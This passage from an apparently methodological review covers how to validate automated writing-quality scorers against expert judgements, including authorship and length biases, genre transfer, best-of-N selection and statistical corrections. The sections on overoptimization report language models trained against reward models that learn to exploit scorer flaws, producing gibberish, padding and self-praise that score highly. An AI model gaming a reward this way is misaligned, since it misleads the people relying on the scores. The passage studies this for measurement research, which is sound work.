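The simplest way to test a scorer for such cues is to calculate its agreement with experts separately for pairs of human texts, pairs from one language model, and mixed pairs. A cue about authorship can't help when both texts have the same source, so much lower agreement on same-source pairs suggests that the scorer uses one. But mixed pairs may also be easier to judge because they differ more in quality, so the comparison should use pairs with similar preference strength, such as those in which 70–80% of experts chose the same text.

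Mixed pairs in which experts prefer the machine text are especially informative. A scorer might agree with experts on 95% of mixed pairs when the experts prefer the human text, but on only 30% when they prefer the machine text. Its overall agreement could still be high if experts usually prefer the human text.

It also helps to report how well the suspected cue does on its own, as Chakrabarty and colleagues did with Pangram. If always choosing the longer text matches experts on 70% of pairs, a scorer that matches them on 72% adds very little.

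### Damage the text

Shuffling the sentences of a story ruins it without changing who wrote them, so a quality scorer should give the shuffled version a much lower score. If the scorer averages separate paragraph scores, the researcher has to shuffle sentences within paragraphs or move them between paragraphs, because reordering whole paragraphs would not change the average.

The researcher should apply the same damage to human and machine texts, and shouldn't select the texts by their scores. If shuffled human stories outscore intact machine stories, while experts prefer the intact ones, the scorer is giving too much weight to the source. A scorer that passes this test could still fail on the texts in a real study, since few of them are so badly damaged.

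### Match length and style

The paired answers in RM-Bench provide a useful design for detecting cues about style. As *Patterning in Practice* (2026) explains, a language model rewrites each right and wrong answer so that both exist in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting such as headings. Combining every style of right answer with every style of wrong answer gives nine pairs:

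| | Wrong answer short | Wrong answer detailed | Wrong answer formatted |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right answer short** | normal | hard | hard |
| **Right answer detailed** | easy | normal | hard |
| **Right answer formatted** | easy | easy | normal |

A scorer that gives higher scores to long, formatted answers whatever their content will pick the right answer in the easy pairs and the wrong one in the hard pairs. A scorer that scored answers on content alone would do equally well on both, so the difference in accuracy shows how strongly style affects the scores.

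*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on the hard pairs. Their accuracy ranged from 45% to 60% and averaged 52.5%, barely better than guessing. The paper also collected real chatbot comparisons in which people had preferred an answer that was shorter than the other and no more heavily formatted. Four of the five models agreed with people on only 20–36% of these pairs, and the fifth agreed on 51%.

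The results on real comparisons probably overstate the bias. If longer answers are usually better, careless votes will be more common among pairs where people chose the shorter answer, and even an unbiased scorer will disagree with those votes. RM-Bench avoids this problem because the right answer doesn't depend on a vote.

For stories, a researcher can match pairs by length and formatting before showing them to experts. Matching on vocabulary or sentence structure is riskier, because those are part of what makes writing good.

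### Edit quality without changing the source

A researcher can ask a writer to make a human paragraph worse, for instance by adding clichés or explaining a joke. Both versions then come from human writers, so a lower score for the damaged version can't be due to machine authorship. The expert edits in WQRM's training data don't separate quality from authorship in this way. The median score rises by 0.2 with each edit, but each edit also makes more of the paragraph human-written.

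The reverse test changes a suspected cue and keeps quality the same. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) did this with answers to school maths problems. Each problem had a wrong answer and a right answer of similar length, averaging 184 and 171 words, and a padded version of the right answer that averaged 477 words. A scorer without a length bias should score the right answer above the wrong one equally often, whether or not the right answer is padded.

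All five scorers tested failed. An older one performed at chance when the right and wrong answers had similar lengths, but usually scored the right answer higher when it was padded. Several newer scorers gave padded answers lower scores, sometimes so low that a wrong answer scored higher than a padded right one. Their developers had selected the training data to remove the bias toward long answers, and seem to have overcorrected.

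Adding "I'm not entirely sure" to correct answers lowered scorers' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. *One Bias After Another* also reports that scorers give some texts higher or lower scores because they resemble the style of particular language models. Researchers who use a scorer to compare models could therefore mistake stylistic resemblance for better writing.

An edit can change more than the cue being tested. If a language model lengthens a human paragraph, for example, the new version is also partly machine-written. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) deals with this by having a language model write both versions, one with the cue and one without. The scorers favoured the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, compared with 33.7% for people, and the version with more jargon in 47.5%, compared with 20.9% for people. People may have good reasons to like some extra length, so only the difference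 between the scorers' preferences and people's is a sign of bias.

### Add the cue to the regression

When editing the texts isn't practical, a researcher can add the suspected cue to the regression that predicts expert choices from score gaps:

log-odds that an expert chooses A = a × gap + c × (cue in A − cue in B)

For authorship, the cue is 1 for a human text and 0 for a machine text. The slope a now shows how much the score gap predicts expert judgement among pairs with the same kind of author. If a is clearly positive without the cue and close to zero with it, the gaps contain little information beyond authorship.

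A negative c means that experts like the human text less than the scores predict. Dividing −c by a converts this difference into score points. If a is 0.43, the rough estimate for WQRM, and c is −0.86, a human text must score 2 points higher than a machine text for experts to like the two equally.

This requires mixed pairs in which experts sometimes choose the machine text. If they always choose the human text, as Synthetic Mirror assumes in its labels, c has no upper limit and the result is meaningless. The data should also include pairs from a single source, which help to estimate a separately from c. With 200 independent mixed pairs and a slope of 0.43, the estimate of the human bonus would be accurate to within about 0.6 points at best.

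The same equation works for cues that researchers can count. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) uses length in characters, counts of paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold markers, and the number of words two texts share. When authorship is mixed or uncertain, an AI detector's score could serve as the cue.

A feature that predicts people's preferences may also be a legitimate reason for them. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, added four features to models that predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer: length, toxicity, whether the reply refused the request, and its similarity to the prompt. Performance rose from below 0.74 to as much as 0.84, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But people can reasonably dislike toxic replies. Similarly, if a story is better because its author cut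 it, controlling for length will remove part of the real difference in quality. Researchers should therefore report the slope both with and without controlling for the feature.

Correcting a scorer for a known cue can help. Liu and colleagues adjusted the final layer of their five reward models to reduce the influence of features such as length and confidence. On pairs where people had preferred the shorter answer, the models' agreement with them rose by an average of 18 points. But *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns that scorers rely on several related cues at once, so suppressing one can increase the effect of another. It cites two length corrections that lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the error rate on prompts where people favoured the longer answer. After any correction, researchers need to repeat the tests for the other cues.

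## Does the match hold for other kinds of text, or for text chosen because it scores high?

An expert panel validates a scorer on particular texts. Researchers may then apply it to a new genre, to writing from a new source or to work for readers with different tastes. They may also use it to pick high-scoring texts or to train a model to produce them. Such texts differ from ordinary ones even within the same genre.

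### General-purpose scorers on creative writing

The creative-writing pairs in *Beyond Correctness* form a benchmark called WritingPreferenceBench, with 1,200 pairs in English and 600 in Chinese. The four standard scorers averaged 52.7%, and fourteen prompted judges from 2025 averaged 53.9%. The study also tested three other reward models that write out their reasoning before they choose a text, and the best of them reached 81.8%.

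The 81.8% is one model's result on English. The same model scored 73.3% on Chinese, and the three reasoning models averaged about 65% across both languages. Another reasoning model of the same size scored 56.8% on English, so written reasoning alone can't explain the 81.8%. These models also output a choice, not a score, so like prompted judges they give no score gap to validate.

Accuracy on the English pairs varied by genre:

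| Genre | RM-Mistral (standard) | Skywork-Llama (standard) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (prompted) | RM-R1-Qwen2.5 (reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional documents | 65.2% | 53.6% | 70.3% | 79.3% |
| Promotion and communication | 60.0% | 56.3% | 66.5% | 76.0% |
| Non-fiction | 54.8% | 60.6% | 68.0% | 91.4% |
| Fiction | 62.9% | 49.0% | 65.7% | 89.6% |
| Humour | 64.9% | 52.2% | 58.5% | 72.9% |
| Poetry | 72.0% | 56.0% | 80.0% | 92.0% |
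| Scripts | 78.3% | 65.2% | 34.8% | 85.9% |
| Role-playing | 44.8% | 41.4% | 72.4% | 65.5% |
| All | 62.6% | 53.1% | 65.7% | 81.8% |

The most extreme results come from very few pairs. On Chinese poetry, one standard scorer got 18.2% and another 81.8%. These equal 2 and 9 out of 11, and nearly all the other results for that genre are also multiples of one eleventh, so it probably contains 11 pairs. Guessing on 11 pairs would give a result at least this far from 50% about 7% of the time. By the same reasoning, English poetry, scripts and role-playing have fewer than 30 pairs each. Differences between the larger genres, such as the reasoning model's 90% on fiction and 73% on humour, are more reliable.

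The 52.7% average may also be inaccurate, because the published English results for two of the four standard scorers are identical in all eight genres, which is probably a copying error. RM-Mistral's 62.6% is well above chance on 1,200 pairs, so a scorer that outputs a single number can learn something about creative writing. The pairs are less closely matched on length than the benchmark's design suggests. The preferred English texts vary three times as much in length as the rejected ones, with a tail of very long texts, so a scorer could still benefit from preferring longer texts.

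In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) found a similar drop on Chinese writing. A Skywork scorer with 94.3% accuracy on RewardBench got 56.4% on creative and cultural writing and 56.3% on everyday texts such as messages and social media posts. Their own scorer, trained on 200,000 preference pairs that included 30,000 about writing, got 64.7% and 62.8%. Its RewardBench accuracy was slightly lower, at 92.9%, so choosing between the two by RewardBench would have meant picking the worse one for writing.

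### WQRM on news, answers and stories

WQRM learned from single paragraphs of fiction and creative non-fiction. *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* applied it to news articles, which averaged 871 words, and to answers to search queries, which averaged 55. Professional copy-editors marked the problems in each text and said whether it was "slop", meaning low-quality text of the kind associated with AI. Besides the correlations between WQRM's scores and the number of marked problems, mentioned earlier, the study reports weaker ones with the overall label:

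| | News | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Overall "slop" label | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Number of marked problems | 0.48 | 0.19 |

The four figures are probably magnitudes with the minus signs left out. All four are positive. Taken literally, that would mean WQRM gives higher scores to worse texts, but the study interprets them as showing that quality falls as problems increase.

The weak correlation with the overall label may be due more to disagreement among the copy-editors than to WQRM. For news, Cohen's kappa between pairs of copy-editors was −0.15, 0.06 and 0.29, an average of 0.07. If two people's labels correlate at only 0.07, the best possible score would correlate with one person's labels at about √0.07, or 0.26. WQRM's correlation of 0.25 is close to that maximum. But the kappas come from only 45 shared articles, so the true maximum could be much higher.

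The number of marked problems is a more informative measure, and by that measure WQRM did much worse on answers than on news. One likely reason is that the two genres have different standards. The copy-editors' overall labels depended mostly on padding, irrelevance and one-sidedness in news, and mostly on factual errors and poor structure in answers. A model trained on edits to prose style has little basis for checking facts. WQRM's scores for answers also fell in a narrower range, mostly 5.5 to 7.0, which lowers a correlation even when the underlying relationship is the same.

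Authorship may also explain part of the difference. People wrote some of the news articles, but language models wrote all the answers. If the human articles had fewer problems, WQRM's bonus for human prose would raise the correlation for news but not for answers. Recalculating the news correlation for machine-written articles alone would test this.

WQRM did no better than chance on whole stories. *STORYALIGN* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) introduced a test of 1,133 items, each with four stories for one prompt. WQRM gave the preferred story the highest score 24.0% of the time, and guessing would give 25%. Language models proposed most of the preferences and people then checked them, so these aren't pure expert labels. But other models predicted them better than chance. GPT-4o matched them 66.3% of the time and ArmoRM, a general-purpose scorer, 49.7%.

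Xia and colleagues also sorted the items by the quality that most distinguished the preferred story. WQRM was right on 31.1% of items where that quality was fluency, but on only 16.6% where it was coherence, and the second figure is clearly worse than guessing. Like the stitched-fragment test, this suggests that WQRM's scores depend on surface features of the prose and not on how a story fits together.

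The bonus for human prose doesn't seem to have helped here. For about 250 prompts, the candidates included a human story from a Reddit forum, and that story was the preferred one. If WQRM had chosen all of these stories, its overall accuracy of 24.0% would mean it got only about 2% of the remaining items right. It therefore probably missed many of the human stories, so a bias that researchers have measured on award-winning authors may not apply to amateurs.

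### Newer scorers on unseen tasks

Training on the right genre helps a great deal. Xia and colleagues trained a story scorer on about 100,000 pairs, and it picked the preferred story 75.0% of the time. With a different base model, the same data produced a scorer that was right only 61.4% of the time. Both figures are for a single genre, since the training and test stories came partly from the same Reddit forum. About 30,000 of the training pairs matched a human story with a language model's deliberately flawed rewrite of it, which could teach the scorer to recognise human authorship.

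For scientific writing, there is a direct test on new tasks. Şahinuç, Dutta and Gurevych (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Scientific Writing Evaluation*, trained a model that reads the scoring criteria along with each text, so a researcher can give it new criteria without retraining it. They compared its accuracy with that of the language model they started from:

| Task | In the training data? | Before training | After training |
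|---|---|---|---|
| Rating how useful peer reviews are | yes | 49% | 69% |
| Judging related-work sections | yes | 76% | 83% |
| Judging revisions to papers | no | 73% | 78% |
| Matching assessments of novelty | no | 71% | 74% |

Training raised accuracy by 20 and 7 points on the familiar tasks but by only 5 and 3 on the new ones. The 3-point gain, on the novelty test, means little because the two assessments match in 56 of the 76 pairs, so always answering that they match would also be 74% accurate. On revisions, a newer language model of similar size reached 81% without any special training.

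A scorer can also transfer well to another writing benchmark that measures something other than quality. Ren, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *From Coarse to Fine*, took writing instructions with several requirements, removed some of the requirements, and had a language model answer each version. They ranked the answers by how many requirements the model had seen. Their scorer, trained on answers produced the same way, had a rank correlation of 0.95 with this order, close to the 0.96 for people. But the ranking places a dull story that meets every requirement above a brilliant one that misses the word limit. The result is therefore good evidence that the scorer detects missing requirements, but almost no evidence that its scores track the quality of the prose.

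### A lost ordering or a changed scale?

When expert agreement falls in a new genre, the researcher needs to know whether larger score gaps still go with stronger preferences. In this invented example, the first column of rates follows the rough curve for WQRM:

| Score gap | Original genre | Essays | Poems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 55% | 51% |
| 2.5 | 75% | 62% | 49% |
| 4 | 85% | 69% | 50% |

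The scorer still orders essays usefully, but agreement with experts rises more slowly with the score gap, at a slope of 0.20 instead of 0.43. The researcher can keep the scorer and fit a new curve for essays. On that curve, 75% agreement requires a gap of 5.5 points, and few pairs will be that far apart on a 10-point scale. For poems, the best curve is flat at 50%, so the scores don't predict which poem experts prefer, and converting them can't fix this. The researcher needs another scorer, or enough expert labels on poems to retrain this one.

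Fitting a new slope takes far fewer labels than training a scorer. With 100 independent pairs spread evenly over gaps from 0 to 4, the 95% interval for a true slope of 0.20 is about ±0.18, which is just enough to rule out both a flat line and the old slope of 0.43. With 50 pairs the interval widens to about ±0.26, which is too wide to tell whether the score gaps still track quality on a different scale or no longer track it at all.

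Equally good texts can also get different scores depending on their genre, as they can depending on the instruction, and the researcher can't detect this by comparing poems only with other poems. Before comparing poems with stories, the researcher has to have experts rate both on a common scale and check the ratings against the scores. If the differences between the poems' ratings and scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, 36 rated poems are enough to estimate the average difference to within about half a point.

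One curve for a whole genre can still average over types of text that need different curves, such as comic and serious essays. The new pairs should therefore cover the main types in the study, even if there are too few pairs to fit a curve for each type.

### Why the best of 20 is worse than it looks

Selecting texts by score causes errors even in a familiar genre. Suppose each text's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with the same standard deviation. If we set average quality to zero and use that standard deviation as the unit, the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41.

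The highest of 20 values from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The best of 20 texts by score will therefore have a score of about 1.87 × 1.41, or 2.64. Quality and error contribute equally to the variation in scores, so on average half of the 2.64 is quality and the other half is error. More generally, the share that is quality is

variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

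| Candidates | Score of the winner | Its quality | Its error | Quality of the truly best text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 1.03 |
| 20 | 2.64 | 1.32 | 1.32 | 1.87 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

Best-of-N selection works in this example, since the winner is always better than an average text. But the winner's score overestimates the improvement, and the overestimate grows with the number of candidates. Averaging over many instructions doesn't remove it, because the winners' errors are mostly positive. Running the same scorer again doesn't help, because it repeats the same errors.

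A curve fitted to expert choices already allows for this if the pairs come from the same pool of texts. In the example, any text that scores 2.64 has an expected quality of 1.32, whether or not it won a contest. The curve fails when a study compares selected texts with unselected ones from another source. If an author's stories have an average quality of 2.64, a typical one also scores 2.64, with no expected error. It has the same score as the best of 20 machine stories but twice the expected quality. A study that compares the best of 20 machine stories with ordinary human stories is therefore biased towards the machine, even if the scorer has no preference for either.

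### When stronger selection lowers quality

In the example above, quality keeps rising with the number of candidates because very large errors are as rare as very high quality. A scorer may have a flaw that breaks this pattern. Suppose that one text in 1,000 exploits such a flaw, perhaps by repeating a kind of phrase that the scorer overrates, and scores 10 despite a quality of −3:

| Candidates | Chance that a flawed text wins | Average quality of the winner |
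|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.4% | 0.71 |
| 20 | 2% | 1.23 |
| 100 | 10% | 1.32 |
| 1,000 | 63% | −1.05 |

The winner's average score rises with each row of the table, but its quality peaks and then drops below that of a random text. An expert panel that read 100 random texts would have a 90% chance of seeing no flawed ones, so the validation would probably not reveal the problem.

Training a language model against a scorer is riskier than using the scorer to pick from a fixed pool, where the only flawed texts it can pick are those that turned up by chance. During training, the model gets a high reward whenever it produces a flawed text that the scorer overrates, so it learns to produce more of them. A flaw that began in one text in 1,000 can spread to most of the output.

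Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this rise and fall in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human labels at every stage would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, then used these for best-of-N selection and for training a language model. As they optimized harder against the smaller models, those models' scores kept rising, while the gold scores rose and then fell.

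For best-of-N selection, the gain in gold score followed the formula

gain = d × (α − β × d)

where d² = log N − (N − 1) / N. The distance d measures how far selection has moved the texts from the language model's ordinary output. The constant α reflects how much selection helps at first, and β how quickly the scorer's errors eat into the gain. The gold score peaks when d reaches α / (2β). Since d grows slowly, from 1.4 for 20 candidates to 2.4 for 1,000, a modest best-of-N contest often stops before the peak. Training can move the output much further. Larger reward models and more training labels gave higher peaks.

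### Training on judgements of stories

In October 2026, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov applied the same design to creative writing in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. They trained a large gold model on the Reddit story pairs of Fein and colleagues, and it matched the votes on 79% of new pairs. They then trained smaller judges on the gold model's labels. Some judges chose the better of two stories immediately, and others reasoned first. The researchers then trained language models to write stories that these judges preferred, with the judges comparing fresh stories throughout.

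Judges that reasoned first agreed with the gold model more often than immediate judges did on fixed pairs of human stories, at every size tested. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the writing model trained by the immediate judge reached a higher peak score from the gold model. The average advantage was 126 points on the Elo scale (the Bradley-Terry scale in units where 400 points means odds of 10 to 1), so the gold model would prefer the better writer's story about 67% of the time.

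Training for longer sometimes undid the gains. In one run with a reasoning judge, the writing model peaked at 803 Elo and ended at 501, so the gold model would score a story from the peak above one from the end about 85% of the time. With that kind of judge, larger writing models also began to decline earlier. The largest peaked after about 130 steps and the next largest after about 320. In a separate test, a partly trained judge with 79.2% accuracy produced a better writing model than the fully trained version of the same judge, which had 82.3% accuracy.

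However, the gold rating doesn't always fall within a given amount of training. Raychev and colleagues varied how strongly training kept the writing model close to its starting point. The weakest restraint they tried gave the highest gold rating, with no sign yet that training had gone too far.

The study's main weakness is that a model defines quality throughout. The gold model, the judges and the writing models all belong to one family, and the gold model answers immediately, as the more successful judges do. The gold model and those judges may share preferences that readers don't have. When Raychev and colleagues asked a different language model to compare 80 pairs of stories, it chose the story from the model trained with the immediate judge in 42 pairs, which is indistinguishable from a tie. In one of the runs that the gold model rated highly, 94% of the stories opened with the same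 line, which a reader would notice after ten stories but not after one.

Jia and colleagues describe a more obvious failure. They trained one language model against their standard scorer, and another, Writing-Zero, with a judge that writes a critique of two texts before scoring them. They tested both on WritingBench, a public automated benchmark, and with a separate scorer that they had trained on human preferences:

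| Model | WritingBench | Separate scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6.89 | 1.23 |
| Trained against the standard scorer | 8.87 | 2.83 |
| Writing-Zero | 8.29 | 3.84 |
| DeepSeek-R1, for comparison | 8.55 | 3.20 |

The model trained against the standard scorer got the highest WritingBench result in the comparison, although some of its responses had become unreadable gibberish. Its responses were also 45% longer than Writing-Zero's and contained seven times as much text explaining how well they met the request. WritingBench was not used in training, so checking with a second automated measure is weak protection against this problem, because two automated measures can share a weakness, such as giving longer responses higher scores.

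The separate scorer ranked this model below the other trained models but still gave it more than twice the untrained model's score. That scorer is also a learned model and may have overrated some of the bad output too. The standard scorer had been the more accurate of the two reward models on fixed pairs of creative writing, at 64.7% to 57.5%. As in the story study, the reward model that was more accurate on existing texts was worse to train against, though Jia and colleagues also changed the training method.

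People compared two later models, both built from a better-trained base, on 166 tasks. They preferred the one trained with the critique-writing judge on 28 tasks and the one trained against the standard scorer on 18, and saw no difference on the other 120. The model trained against the standard scorer did slightly better on WritingBench. The human result could easily be chance, so neither measure shows which model writes better.

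### When to convene a new panel

Researchers need new expert judgements when the genre, typical length, kind of author or intended reader changes. They also need them when a study's scores fall outside the range the original panel covered, because the curve there is a guess. They always need a new panel for a model trained against the scorer, even if its scores look ordinary, because training changes which texts receive a given score.

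The experts should read texts from the study itself. To test best-of-20 selection, they would compare the winner for each instruction with a random candidate from the same 20. Suppose the average gap in these pairs is 1.5 points and the existing curve predicts 66% agreement. If experts prefer the winner in only 52 of 100 pairs, the 95% interval is about 42% to 62%, which excludes 66%, so the curve does not hold for these pairs. The nine writers who tested WQRM read edits that it had picked from 20 candidates, which supports using WQRM for best-of-20 selection but not for training a model.

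Comparing a winner with a random candidate doesn't show whether the scorer can tell the best few texts apart, so some pairs should come from the top of the ranking. Xia and colleagues went further and had people rank all 16 candidate stories for each of about 100 prompts, so they could check any scorer's choice against the same rankings. Their own scorer picked a better story than ArmoRM did for 69% of the prompts and a worse one for 22%. Ranking 16 stories is hard work, but the rankings remain useful as long as the candidates come from the same language model.

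If the study compares human texts with machine texts selected for high scores, experts also need to judge pairs of one human and one machine text with similar scores. They should split about evenly on these pairs. If they mostly choose the human text, the scores overstate the quality of the machine texts. This could come from the selection or from a bias in the reward model towards machine prose. Having the experts also judge unselected machine texts would separate the two causes.

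Developers should save a model's outputs at several points in training and have experts compare each set with outputs from before training, because a single panel at the end can't show when quality began to fall. Experts should read several outputs from the same point together so they can notice repeated openings and plots. If the developers use these judgements to retrain the scorer, they need to set some aside for testing it.

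## What happens to a study's conclusions when scores replace expert labels?

Sui (2026), in *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers*, used WQRM to test whether less predictable prose is better. Sui measured how predictable sentences were to 28 language models and correlated this with WQRM scores. Less predictable sentences tended to have higher scores, but the average correlations were only 0.07 to 0.11 in size. No expert judged the passages, so the finding depends on WQRM's errors being unrelated to predictability.

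### How the study worked

The texts were New Yorker stories, workshop stories by skilled writers, and a third collection that includes amateur fiction from Reddit. At each point in a story, a language model read the text so far and wrote a next sentence as long as the author's. Sui then used the model's word probabilities to calculate how surprising each sentence was. A second measure, context dependence, was how much the preceding text helped the model predict the sentence.

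Because WQRM learned from paragraphs, it scored each sentence together with the human-written text before it, in passages of 150 to 400 words. The average correlations with WQRM's scores were:

| Who wrote the last sentence | Surprise | Context dependence |
|---|---|---|
| The author | 0.07 | −0.11 |
| A language model | 0.11 | −0.08 |

Correlations this small explain only about 1% of the variation in scores. The design makes small correlations likely even if surprise matters a great deal, because a 17-word sentence is only 4–11% of a passage and the author wrote the rest in both cases.

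Sui argues that the consistent direction of the correlations matters more than their size. However, within a given collection, the correlations for the authors' sentences all use the same passages and WQRM scores. Only the surprise estimates differ, and most of those are probably similar across language models. A bias in WQRM would affect all 28 models' results in the same way. Passages from the same story also overlap almost completely, because each adds one sentence to the previous one, so there are far fewer independent observations than passages.

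### Does WQRM reward surprise itself?

WQRM was trained on human-edited drafts, which probably biased it towards human prose. Human prose is also less predictable than model prose. In Sui's data, the human authors' sentences were two to four times as surprising to a model as its own sentences, and still 2–16% more surprising when measured with a separate model. WQRM may therefore have learned to reward unexpected words even where they don't improve the writing.

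A very small bias in WQRM would be enough to produce Sui's correlation of about 0.1. Suppose surprise has nothing to do with quality and WQRM scores have a standard deviation of 1 point. If WQRM adds 0.1 points for each standard deviation of surprise, the correlation will be 0.1.

Sui is right that a large correlation would have raised the suspicion that WQRM confuses quality with surprise. But a small correlation doesn't rule this out, because a small bias would produce one. For the authors' sentences, the correlation was about 0.02 in the New Yorker stories and 0.11 in the workshop stories. Sui suggests that the New Yorker stories are already close to the ideal level of surprise, but the same result would appear if WQRM gave nearly all professionally edited prose similar scores.

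Experts could test this explanation by rating a random sample of the passages without seeing the scores. If the expert rating minus the score tends to fall as surprise rises, WQRM overrates surprising prose. Sui acknowledges that the study relied on a single reward model and says future work should add expert judgements. Sui also doesn't claim that unpredictability causes good writing.

### Random and differential error

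Any score can be written as the expert label plus an error. If the errors are unrelated to the property under study, they don't bias the difference between two groups' averages or the slope of a regression line, but they do add noise and weaken correlations. If the errors vary as much as quality does, a true correlation of 0.30 falls to 0.30 / √2, or 0.21.

Differential error is more serious. For two groups of texts,

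difference in average score = difference in average quality + difference in average error

The last term can create a difference, hide one or reverse it, and scoring more texts doesn't shrink it. Suppose the true correlation between surprise and quality is zero, but a biased scorer produces a correlation of 0.1. With 100 independent passages, the 95% interval is about ±0.20, so the researcher would report that the result could be chance. With 10,000, the interval is about ±0.02, which excludes zero, so the researcher would report a relationship that doesn't exist.

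Replacing expert labels with machine-made ones can make a study's conclusions unreliable, even when the replacements are highly accurate. In *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) simulated a regression on machine-made labels that were 90% accurate, and the 95% intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time. They explain that using such labels without correction is safe only if the errors are random and average zero at every value of the explanatory variables, which is rare in practice. In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) found a similar problem when comparing translation systems. Intervals based only on a prompted language model's scores contained the true difference about 30% of the time.

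### A false finding about student essays

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) gives an example using 860 real essays on four topics, written by students in the United States who were learning English. Trained raters had scored every essay from 1 to 5. The average scores for the four topics ranged only from 3.06 to 3.15 and did not differ significantly (p = 0.47).

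Arawjo then averaged the scores of six prompted language models. On a random sample of 30 essays per topic, these averages agreed with the raters at a weighted kappa of 0.66, conventionally called "substantial agreement". Yet the models' scores differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002). Essays on distance learning scored 0.17 points below essays on positive attitudes. The models' main errors were overrating essays about being busy by 0.15 points and underrating those about distance learning by 0.06.

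After Arawjo corrected the scores with the raters' labels for the sampled essays, the finding disappeared (p = 0.31). In 300 repetitions with different random samples, the corrected analysis produced a false finding 3.7% of the time, the same rate as an analysis of the sampled human labels alone. The uncorrected analysis would produce the false finding every time, because the models' scores don't depend on which essays the raters sampled.

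Two judges can agree closely on most texts even if one scores a particular group slightly higher. In Arawjo's simulations with 1–5 ratings, biased judges produced the most false findings when their agreement with humans was between 0.80 and 0.90, which is usually considered almost perfect. This is probably because a judge with little random error gives very precise averages, so even a small bias becomes statistically significant. Unbiased judges produced false findings at the normal 5% rate.

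Differential error can also hide a real improvement. Arawjo constructed data in which new instructions made a program's written feedback 1.5 points better out of 25, but also shorter. The simulated judge scored longer feedback higher, so its scores showed no difference between the old and new versions. Correcting those scores with 15 human labels per version gave an estimated improvement of 1.43 points, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32. With samples this small, the correction changed the verdict in only about 63% of repetitions.

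### Correcting scores with a random sample of expert labels

The correction uses expert labels to estimate the scorer's average error in each group. Experts label a random sample of the group's texts, and the researcher calculates

corrected average = average score on all texts + average of (expert label − score) on the labelled texts

Suppose a study uses WQRM to score 5,000 human stories and 5,000 machine stories, and experts rate 60 of each on the same scale:

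| | Human stories | Machine stories | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, all texts | 8.0 | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| Average of (expert label − score) | −1.2 | +0.3 | −1.5 |
| Corrected average | 6.8 | 6.3 | 0.5 |

The experts thought WQRM overrated the human stories and slightly underrated the machine ones, so three-quarters of the original difference disappears. The interval depends mostly on how much the individual corrections vary. If they have a standard deviation of 1.5 points in each group, the standard error of the difference is

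√(1.5² / 60 + 1.5² / 60) = 0.27

The 95% interval is therefore 0.5 ± 0.54, or −0.04 to 1.04. It includes zero, so the study can't establish that the human stories are better. It does show that at least about half of the 2-point difference was scoring error.

Scoring another million stories would hardly narrow this interval, because the uncertainty comes from having only 120 expert labels. Experts would have to rate about 280 stories per group to narrow the interval to ±0.25. Arawjo warns against subtracting the average error and then treating the adjusted scores as expert ratings. If the scores have a standard deviation of 1 point within each group, that mistake would give an interval of ±0.04 instead of ±0.54.

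The same formula can be rearranged to show why a biased scorer does no harm:

corrected average = average expert label + (average score on all texts − average score on labelled texts)

The scorer now serves only to check whether the labelled texts happen to be better or worse than the rest. If the labelled texts are chosen at random, the difference in average score between the two groups averages zero over repeated draws, however biased the scorer is. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows that, for yes/no labels, the corrected average is unbiased at any sample size.

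The sampling has to be random within each group. If a researcher picks stories because they look interesting or have surprising scores, the scorer's errors on them may not represent its errors on the rest. The labelled stories also can't come from the scorer's training data, because its errors are probably smaller there. The correction treats expert labels as the truth, so the experts shouldn't know who or what wrote each story. Otherwise, if they dislike machine writing on principle, that bias will carry into the corrected averages.

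Experts can also choose between texts instead of rating them. Suppose a curve fitted to earlier choices predicts that experts would choose the human story in 70% of all pairs. On a random sample of new pairs, it predicts 69%, but the experts choose the human story in 54%. Subtracting this 15-point overestimate from 70% gives a corrected figure of 55% for all pairs.

### Prediction-powered inference

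This method is now widely known as prediction-powered inference. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) developed it for averages, quantiles and regression coefficients in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, and proved that the intervals are valid without any assumptions about the model that makes the predictions. The formula for averages is older than the name, and survey statisticians know this formula as the difference estimator, as Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *No Free Lunch*.

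The basic correction can be less precise than using the expert labels alone. Suppose the labels in the example above have a standard deviation of 1.2 points within each group. The 60 labels per group would then give an interval of ±0.43 on their own, compared with ±0.54 after the correction. The corrected interval is wider because the scorer's errors vary more than the labels do.

*PPI++* (2023) solves this by giving the scores a weight, λ:

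average expert label + λ × (average score on all texts − average score on labelled texts)

A λ of 0 uses only the expert labels, and a λ of 1 gives the original correction. When far more texts have scores than expert labels, the best λ is the slope of a line that predicts expert labels from scores. In the example, if WQRM's scores have a standard deviation of 1 point within each group, the other figures imply that the scores' correlation with the expert labels is only 0.08. The best λ is then about 0.1, so the estimate comes almost entirely from the expert labels.

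### Corrections for regression

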